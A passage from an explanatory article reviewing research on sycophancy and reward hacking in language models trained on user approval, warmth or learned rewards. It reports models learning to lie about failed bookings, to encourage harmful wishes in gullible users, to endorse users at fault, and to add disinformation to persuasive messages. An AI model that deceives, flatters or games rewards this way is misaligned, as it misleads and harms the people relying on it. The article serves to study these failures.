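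Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive figures over the testers' impressions and released the update.

The live test was a weak check because it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model trained partly to please users will tend to do well on these measures. As with Meta's 0.95, the reward and the measure of success were too similar for their agreement to be reassuring.

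On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then announced that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when live tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new models early.

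In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That might reduce flattery that users later regret. But long-term signals are harder to use, and Han and colleagues warn that retention in particular is difficult to predict from individual responses. Some users may also stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that always takes their side.

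It is unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed to the episode. OpenAI calls its assessment early, and its post reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody yet understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Users who reward harmful answers

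*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published some months earlier, had isolated the effect of user feedback in a controlled experiment. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users and rate its answers. They trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with more simulated users.

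| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk resembling therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the risks |
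| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Before training, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, apart from some of its advice on risky first steps. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. It also appeared in larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the team then made only a minority of users gullible and had the rest reward sound answers. Even when 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else properly.

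The formula for the best policy helps explain why a small minority is enough. It applies separately to each prompt, which here included a description of the user. If an encouraging answer earns $a$ more reward from a gullible user than a sound answer does, training multiplies the odds of encouragement for that user by $e^{a/\beta}$, however many other users there are. Real training could have missed such a small group because it supplied few examples, but it still picked the group up.

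The obvious safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini screen out harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying to talking users out of their trips, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models, and with 2% gullible users, the therapy model scored the same as the original.

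Williams and colleagues simulated both the users and their ratings, and they concede that the setting where the model advises on risky steps is unrealistic. So their experiment can't show how many real people reward harmful answers. It does show that developers can't rely on the rarity of such people to prevent harm, at least if a model can recognise them. Testing this on real users would have been expensive, and it would have been ethically doubtful because the model would have encouraged some of them to take drugs.

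### A simulated user's mood as the reward

Researchers have since made a simulated user's mood the main reward for training supportive chatbots. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025), from Tencent, uses a language model to play users, each with a personality, a troubling story and a private goal. After each chatbot response, the simulator reasons about how the character would feel and updates a mood score on a scale of 0 to 100. The conversation's final score, divided by 100, is the reward.

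Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on an emotional support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user as the training, so the score mainly shows that the model could also please simulated users in new scenarios. Praise and empathy became much more common in its responses, while advice remained rare. However, a separate language model acting as judge rated it higher after training on all five skills assessed, including the quality of suggested solutions.

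Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because each change of mood follows from written reasoning, but that reasoning is still a language model's guess about a fictional person. They also argue that the chatbot did not exploit the reward, since its scores did not rise simply because its answers got longer, but this rules out only one of many possible shortcuts.

Another possible shortcut is to take the user's side. Some of the simulated users are validation-seekers, who privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) count 24.6% of the original training users as validation-seekers. They trained models with this share set to 0%, 12%, 24.6% and 50%, and hid each user's goal from the model.

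They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in half of them. A language model judged whether each response cleared the poster without naming any fault of theirs. The readers' verdicts are a community's normative judgements, so the test measures how a reward for pleasure affects agreement with a norm.

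The original model cleared 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seekers left this rate at 34% to 36%, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by about 3 points, or by 4 points according to a second judge. Asking the model to say directly if the poster was wrong barely helped. In the models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, the rate rose by 11 points with this request and by 13 points without it.

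The models had not become worse at recognising fault. Zhang and colleagues established this with two measures from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to say yes:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

Here $H$ is the share of blameless posters the model clears, $F$ is the share of at-fault posters it clears, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher $d'$ means the model is better at telling the two groups apart, and a lower $c$ means it more readily clears posters of either kind. The original model had $H = 61\%$ and $F = 34\%$, which gives a $d'$ of 0.69 and a $c$ of 0.07.

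Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ by 0.12. If the original model shifted by these amounts, it would clear about 79% of blameless posters and wrongly clear 50% of those at fault, instead of a third. The correlation between its judgements and the readers' verdicts would still rise slightly, from 0.27 to 0.30, so a developer who monitored only that correlation would think that nothing had gone wrong.

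The same formula that explains how a model can target gullible users also explains why this one lowered its bar for everybody. Let $s$ be the share of validation-seekers, $a$ the extra reward they give for being cleared, and $b$ the extra reward that other users give for a candid answer. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the best policy multiplies the odds of clearing a poster by

$$e^{(sa-(1-s)b)/\beta}$$

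The odds therefore rise with $s$ for every user, including those who want candour. A large enough $b$ would in principle cancel the effect, but the model seldom challenged users during training, so those who might have preferred a challenge had little chance to reward one.

When Zhang and colleagues told the model each user's goal during training, its false reassurance shifted mostly to users seeking validation. The model cleared at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. Among the other posters who were at fault, it cleared fewer than the original model did. Williams and colleagues had found a similar pattern. Including the user's goal did not bring the model's judgements closer to the readers' verdicts.

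About three quarters of the effect remained when the team replaced the mood score with a language model's rating of the whole conversation. The rater wasn't shown the user's goal, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. But it could still read the user's replies, so it probably gave higher marks to conversations in which the user sounded pleased. Scores on standard sycophancy tests changed by no more than about 4 points in the main set of trained models, and scores on a popular benchmark of emotional intelligence showed no pattern.

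These results come mainly from one small model and one simulator, and nobody has repeated the experiment with real users. Published models offer some support. Other groups had trained six usable models for empathy, and five of these were more likely than their original models to tell posters who were at fault that they weren't, even when the posters had asked for honesty. But these models differ from their originals in many ways. The team had predicted the effect for two of them, and one of those two did not clearly show it.

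A more refined mood reward might not solve the problem. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the scoring criteria at each turn to the stage of the conversation and the user's emotions. This raised scores on three benchmarks, but the paper warns that such a reward can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated users who reward being challenged, which would increase $b$. They also tried penalising the model directly for absolving users who wanted to reflect on their own conduct. The penalty reduced false reassurance in some training runs and increased it in others.

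## Does a warmer or more agreeable model give sounder advice?

Training on users' reactions gave Meta's chatbot a more cheerful tone and probably helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic. Tone and agreement differ, since a doctor can kindly tell a patient that a home remedy won't work. Developers need to know whether a language model can learn a kind tone without also learning to agree.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They defined warmth as how much a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, by signalling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability.

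They had GPT-4o write warmer versions of 3,667 answers from 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. They told it to preserve the exact meaning, content and factual accuracy, and checked a sample of 50 messages against the originals. They then trained the five models to imitate the warmer answers.

They tracked the change with SocioT Warmth, a score that measures how much more probable a text is under GPT-2 after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". Scores levelled off after two passes through the training data, so the team tested the models at that stage. Human raters also found the new outputs warmer.

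The tests had 500 questions each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. The models answered in free text and GPT-4o marked the answers. Some versions of the questions included a sentence about the user's feelings, or a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe.

| Questions | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
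| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |
| All subjects, nothing added | 7.4 |
| All subjects, user admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| All subjects, user is sad | 11.9 |
| All subjects, user states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| All subjects, user is emotional and states a wrong belief | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap, so sadness seems to matter more than emotion in general.

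### Percentages and percentage points

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the subject. Ibrahim and colleagues report an average relative increase in errors of 60.3%, which would turn an error rate of 10% into 16%. This sounds much larger than the average rise of 7.4 percentage points, but the two figures are consistent.

The paper's abstract reports a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeated that range for the press. The average rises are lower. Only the versions with sadness or a wrong belief exceed 10 points, and none comes near 30. The range may describe the worst-affected models and question types. The claim that warm models were "about 40%" more likely to affirm wrong beliefs is relative, and the corresponding absolute rise in errors is 11 points.

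The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reported that sadness nearly doubled the gap between warm and original models, from a baseline of 6.8 points to 11.9. The published version uses a baseline of 7.43 and gives an increase of 60%, so the size of the sadness effect depends partly on the choice of baseline.

### Imitating warmth is not maximising it

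Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi(y_{\text{warm}}\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far and $y_{\text{warm}}$ is the rewritten answer. The formula contains no warmth score for the policy to increase, so over-optimisation can't explain the errors. If GPT-4o followed its instructions, the examples also contained no new mistakes to copy.

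More likely, the models had already learned to associate warm language with agreeing with people. Human writing contains many softened truths and white lies told to protect a relationship, so training a model to sound like a close friend could also make it more likely to avoid disagreeing with users.

We can't tell from the experiment what effect a reward for warmth would have. Such a reward could do more damage, because it would favour any answer that scored as warm, including false reassurance. It could do less damage if developers combined it with a KL penalty and a reward for accuracy.

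### Was the warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether such damage explained the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

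The most informative check was training cold models. GPT-4o rewrote the same ChatGPT answers to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and the team trained three of the five models on these rewrites. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points below the original models' to 3 points above. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of comparisons.

A reply published in October 2026 used a different control and reached a different conclusion. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on ChatGPT's original answers, and separately on warm rewrites. Averaged over the three models, the changes in score were:

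| Test | Original answers (points) | Warm rewrites (points) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Medicine | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| Honesty under pressure | −3.3 | +5.0 |

The last test checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pushes it to, for example by asking for an article denying the moon landings. Results on this test varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the other three tests, training on the original answers did about as much harm as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

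The two controls conflict, possibly for several reasons. GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold answers in the Oxford experiment, whereas Shi and colleagues' neutral answers were ChatGPT's own words, so "cold" and "neutral" differ in more than tone. Small models may also be easier to disturb, as Llama-8b's result suggests. Finally, Shi and colleagues tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for softening an answer.

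Warmth probably caused some of the errors in the Oxford study, because the cold models did well after training on the same conversations, but how many is uncertain. Researchers could get a better estimate by having one model write warm, neutral and cold versions of the same answers, then training both large and small models on them.

Shi and colleagues also criticise the SocioT Warmth score, which agreed with people's judgements of which of two responses was more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o acting as a judge. This low agreement doesn't undermine the Oxford experiment, because human raters confirmed that its models had become warmer. But a developer who used the score as a reward for empathy would have a serious problem.

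Qwen2.5-7B was trained with an empathy reward using the method from *PERM* (2026), in which a judge model scores how well a chatbot understands the user's feelings, how warmly it responds and whether it meets the user's unspoken need. The reward also included a general quality score, but it did not check answers against known facts. Empathy on a counselling test rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while scores for general knowledge and honesty under pressure each fell by about 6 points. Scores for mathematics and common misconceptions did not change. The fall in honesty is only seven or eight questions, and this was a single training run, so the result is weak evidence of a trade-off.

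### Advice about who was in the wrong

The soundness of advice about a quarrel depends on shared judgements of how people should behave, so factual tests can't measure it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models' responses with such judgements, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51% of cases.

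The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to have hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

The models also endorsed 47% of actions in a set of statements about deception, illegality and other harm. For general requests for advice, Cheng and colleagues report that models endorsed users "48% more" than people did. This means 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%, so the models' rate was about 87%. The paper's headline figure of 49% is apparently the average of 48, 51 and 47, and so is also in percentage points.

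The team then ran three experiments on how endorsement affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read either an endorsing or a disapproving reply. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of endorsement on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
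|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair was 28%, 21% and 10% lower than in the group that got disapproving replies. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In these letters, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing replies.

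Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair", although its replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view.

This is direct evidence that user approval can conflict with a social norm. Among people the community judged to be at fault, the reply that contradicted the community got better ratings, so the covariance between approval and the norm is negative in this group. For blameless people, an endorsing reply is both welcome and correct, so the harm from rewarding approval would depend on how many users were in the wrong.

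The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on whether participants felt they were right or wanted to make amends. Replies that endorsed the participant were harmful whether they sounded friendly or machine-like. This is compatible with the Oxford result, because Cheng and colleagues changed the tone while holding the content fixed, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to sound warmer also changed the content of its replies.

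The experiments compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral reply, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. No community judged the real conflicts, and some participants who came away feeling more justified may have been right. All the participants lived in the United States. The Reddit verdicts reflect one community's norms, although the first finding held when online workers supplied the judgements instead.

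### Training for sales, votes and attention

Companies and campaigns may want a different kind of approval, from the public. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages per item, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the messages the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

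The second version beat the original model in every task, winning between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons. This table shows the percentage of the second version's messages that GPT-4o flagged for problems.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Election disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
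| Populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or about 32 extra posts in a test set of 1,024. In the paper's example, a trained model's post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, while the news article gave it as at least 78. Llama's social media disinformation fell by more than a quarter. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresented products amounts to about three pitches, which is smaller than the difference between repeated checks of the original model.

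The abstract also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with that 14% rise in deception, but the version of Llama with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in deception. Its election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

Simulated audiences are a particular weakness here because the norm is honesty and the simulated customers could not catch a false claim. They saw only the two pitches, not the product description. Real customers can read reviews or return the product, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications. A language model may also prefer messages written in its own style.

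When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. They also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. That is 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation, which shows that the pitches also became more persuasive to real readers. But these readers were also choosing between two pitches, so the test doesn't show whether dishonesty would increase sales in a real shop.

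El and Zou compared each fine-tuned model with the original, so some of the added deception could come from fine-tuning itself, as Shi and colleagues argue in the case of warmth. Fine-tuning a model on randomly chosen messages would help to separate this effect from that of the training objective.

### Can a model be warm and still be right?

Sometimes the norm requires warmth. If someone writes that their mother has died and asks which forms to fill in, a correct list without any sympathy is rude. A cold model could therefore do well on the Oxford tests and still treat people badly. *PERM* argues that people who disclose something painful expect empathy as well as a solution. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* adds that the right kind of support changes during a conversation, perhaps from reassurance to understanding and then to practical guidance.

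Developers could therefore try to teach a model when to be warm. Shi and colleagues built 4,803 training examples from sources that resembled their tests. Every answer was warm in one version, while the other matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Training on either version changed scores on tests of general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine by at most about 4 points.

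Applying warmth everywhere, however, lowered honesty under pressure in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. The matched tones lowered it by 8 and 6 points in two models and raised it by 20 in the third. Despite the paper's title, this suggests that indiscriminate warmth does have a downside. Even with the matched tones, the models still sided with the user's stated opinion more than 90% of the time, and empathy rose only slightly in two models and fell in the third.

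The same training also helped when users expressed emotion. Adding an emotional sentence to a medical question lowered the untrained Llama model's accuracy from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. After either kind of training, the drop was about 4 points.

A model can also combine some warmth with accuracy through instructions alone. Shi and colleagues compared a minimal prompt, a prompt that asked the model to write like the user's closest friend, and a prompt that put accuracy first and warmth second.

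| Model and prompt | Empathy (out of 5) | Common misconceptions | Medicine | Honesty under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, minimal | 3.67 | 82.0% | 75.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, closest friend | 4.34 | 80.9% | 73.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy first | 3.79 | 85.3% | 76.6% | 66.4% |
| Llama-8B, minimal | 3.47 | 74.3% | 55.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama-8B, closest friend | 4.67 | 57.9% | 42.6% | 38.4% |
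| Llama-8B, accuracy first | 3.78 | 79.9% | 58.6% | 84.8% |

The accuracy-first prompt improved every score in the table over the minimal prompt, including empathy, but it produced much less empathy than the closest-friend prompt. Moderate warmth therefore seems compatible with accuracy, but these prompts don't show that a very warm model can be equally accurate.

Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then added training data on relationship guidance, and Claude Opus 4.7 had half the rate of sycophancy on that subject that Opus 4.6 had. It also improved on other subjects. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, kept to its position, praised ideas in proportion to their merit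 and spoke frankly. These criteria don't measure warmth, so although the lower rate shows that training can reduce sycophancy, it doesn't show whether the advice remained as kind.

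## Do reward models learned from human choices reward more than tone and length?

Developers can train a reward model on people's choices between complete answers instead of picking an attribute to reward. They hope these choices reflect everything people care about in an answer, including norms that nobody thought to list. But the choices come without reasons, so the model may learn to reward something simpler that usually accompanies what the labellers valued.

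### What one reward model learned from 160,800 choices

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, examined a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Its training data included 160,800 pairs of conversations published by Anthropic, in which people had marked the answer they preferred for being helpful or harmless. The team had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the values that the data was supposed to teach. The other 17 included eloquence, sentiment, refusing a request and breaking someone's privacy. The team then fitted a regression of the reward on the features:

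$$r(t) = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \sum_k \beta_k f_k(t) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward for text $t$, and $f_k(t)$ is 1 if the text has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The constant $\alpha_{\text{pair}}$ accounts for what the two texts in a pair share, such as the user's question, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the reward left unexplained. The coefficient $\beta_k$ estimates how many points feature $k$ adds to the reward when the other features stay the same.

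Harmlessness added 2.09 points to the reward, which ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. On the usual reading of such scores, a labeller would choose a harmless answer over an otherwise similar harmful one about 89% of the time. An earlier version of the model, trained on three other datasets but not on these pairs, had a coefficient of −0.85 for harmlessness. The model therefore seems to have learned to reward harmlessness from the human choices in these pairs. Over the same training, the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Positive sentiment also raised the reward, but harmlessness had a larger effect. This is good evidence that a reward model can learn something close to a norm.

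The model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs, down from 43% for the earlier version. Not all of these disagreements are the model's mistakes. GPT-4's labels gave no reason to prefer either answer in 73% of the pairs, and many pairs are hard for a person to judge. In one, a user asks about shooting holes in a real Chinese flag. One answer says "Sure" and then recommends another form of self-expression, while the other tells the user to stop asking questions about the United States government. A model can't learn much about harmlessness from a labeller's choice between these two.

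When GPT-4's labels favoured one answer, they matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model ranked correctly, but in only 34% of the pairs that both ranked wrongly. Some of the 26% is therefore probably noise in the human choices, although GPT-4 and the reward model could also be making the same errors.

To see how much wording mattered, Revel and colleagues had another language model reword a random 1% of the pairs. They told it to change only vocabulary and grammar, and to keep the meaning and intensity of every sentence. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%, and only shifts in sentiment had a significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would newly misrank the pair were 1.13 times as high. When the rejected answer became more positive, they were 1.12 times as high. (The paper's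 sentence about the second figure refers to the preferred answer, but its symbol refers to the rejected one, which makes more sense.)

This effect is small. If 10% of pairs would have flipped anyway, a factor of 1.13 raises the share to about 11%. But the sentiment labels are unreliable. When two smaller language models relabelled a sample, their sentiment labels were sometimes unrelated to GPT-4's. Noisy labels tend to hide real effects, so tone may have a larger effect than this estimate.

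### How much of the reward is length?

None of the 19 features measures length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues later tested the same OpenAssistant model in *One Bias After Another* (2026) and found a correlation of 0.61 between its scores and answer length. The regression may therefore attribute some of the effect of length to eloquence or helpfulness.

Researchers already knew that training on human choices made models write more, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from training came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of data and compared answers of similar length from before and after training. They also trained models using only a score for getting close to a target length, instead of a learned reward.

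| | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the choices | Human labellers | Forum upvotes | Generated automatically |
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

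Language models judged the comparisons and may favour long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the wins. On the general questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, although the chosen answers were longer than those from the model trained for length (141 tokens against 118). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the trained model had to reach its target by adding description.

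With longer training, length stops working. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to rebuild a learned reward from features that anyone can read. Their benchmark was a "gold" reward model with 34 billion parameters. For open-ended questions, their formula was

$$\text{reward} = \text{length} \times \text{variety} \times \text{relevance}$$

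where length is the number of words divided by 100, variety is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct, and relevance is the similarity between question and answer according to a text-retrieval program. For questions with a definite answer, they replaced length and relevance with similarity to a reference answer. They trained models on each version of the formula and scored the outputs every 500 steps. The table gives the rank correlation between the formula's score and the gold score over the course of training, on two datasets.

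| Formula | Anthropic's data | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × variety | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × variety × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Full formula, with the separate rule for definite answers | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Rewarding length alone raised the gold score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then lowered it. Kim and Seo point out that Singhal and colleagues trained for at most 400 steps, which may be why rewarding length worked so well in their study.

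The 0.99 comes from about ten checkpoints in one training run. It means that the gold score kept rising as the formula's score rose, but it does not show that the two rank individual answers alike. On a standard set of preference pairs, the gold model picked the better answer 85.1% of the time and the formula 59.5%, where guessing would give 50%. When GPT-4 judged the results, training on the formula produced 57% of the improvement that training on the gold model did with one dataset, and 67% with the other.

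A learned reward therefore reflects much more than length, variety and relevance, but a formula that makes no reference to right and wrong can produce over half of the measured improvement. Kim and Seo looked only at general helpfulness, and their gold model had learned from an AI's judgements instead of people's. Their results can't show how much of a reward for harmlessness such a formula could replace.

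### Confidence and agreement

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested five models, including the leader of a standard benchmark, on school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded to nearly three times the concise length. The OpenAssistant model was more likely to prefer the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to prefer it when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

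Other preferences remained after the clean-up. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave a higher reward to the one that expressed no doubt. A policy that maximised these rewards would learn to sound certain even when certainty is unwarranted, which conflicts with honesty.

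The five models also rewarded agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then had the user suggest a wrong one. The models favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise found that public reward models gave higher scores, on average, to responses that agreed with a user's misconception than to responses that corrected it, for a significant portion of the questions that contained one.

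### Scores for single words

In a full answer, tone, length and content are hard to separate. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this problem by scoring one-word answers. They used ten leading open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary, at least 128,000 tokens, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words with positive sentiment scored higher, as they should for that question. When the team changed the question to the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher.

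These reward models improved on the sentiment classifiers of 2019 because they took account of whether a feeling suited the question. A classifier would give "love" a high score whatever the question.

Less reassuringly, most of the models scored common words higher than rare ones, and sentiment did not fully explain this. Some models also gave very low scores to the names of groups of people. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with 1.8 million choices that 12,515 users of a website had made about which of two things they ranked higher. The users ranked "Black people" about 200th of some 7,500 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that the models penalise any mention of such terms because the terms appear disproportionately in the rejected, harmful texts in the training data. If so, a reward meant to discourage abuse of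 a group would also discourage talking about the group at all.

Across all items, the average rank correlation was 0.29 between models and users and 0.55 between pairs of models. The low agreement with people is not very surprising, since the website's users are self-selected, they see pictures, and "rank higher" can mean many things. The disagreement between models is more worrying for developers who treat reward models as interchangeable.

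That disagreement comes partly from the language model on which each reward model is built. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma, using 54 versions of the question. The Llama group ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while the Gemma group did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". On positive questions, the Llama group also ranked words about fairness and authority higher, while the Gemma group favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. The underlying language models already differed in the same way on achievement and relationships before any training on human choices.

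The team then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same human choices with the same settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With about 100,000 pairs or more, it largely disappeared, but reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both. Two published reward models, trained by a somewhat different method, kept a wide gap after more than 630,000 pairs. Two companies could therefore pay for the same human judgements and end up rewarding different values, partly because of the text used to train the underlying language models, which the labellers never saw.

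A norm belongs to a group, so it also matters whose views a reward model favours. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) put 493 questions from American opinion surveys to seven reward models. Elle converted the models' scores for each answer into percentages with softmax and compared these with the answers of 60 social groups. The models mostly matched the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. Prompting the models to favour a particular group's views did not overcome the differences.

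A reward model whose scores barely differ will spread its percentages almost evenly, so it will appear close to any group that is itself divided. The closest group may therefore not be the one whose opinions a policy would learn from the model. Still, where groups hold different norms, a single score can't fit them all, and the labellers' choices don't show which group's norms should prevail.

### Book reviews that are always kind

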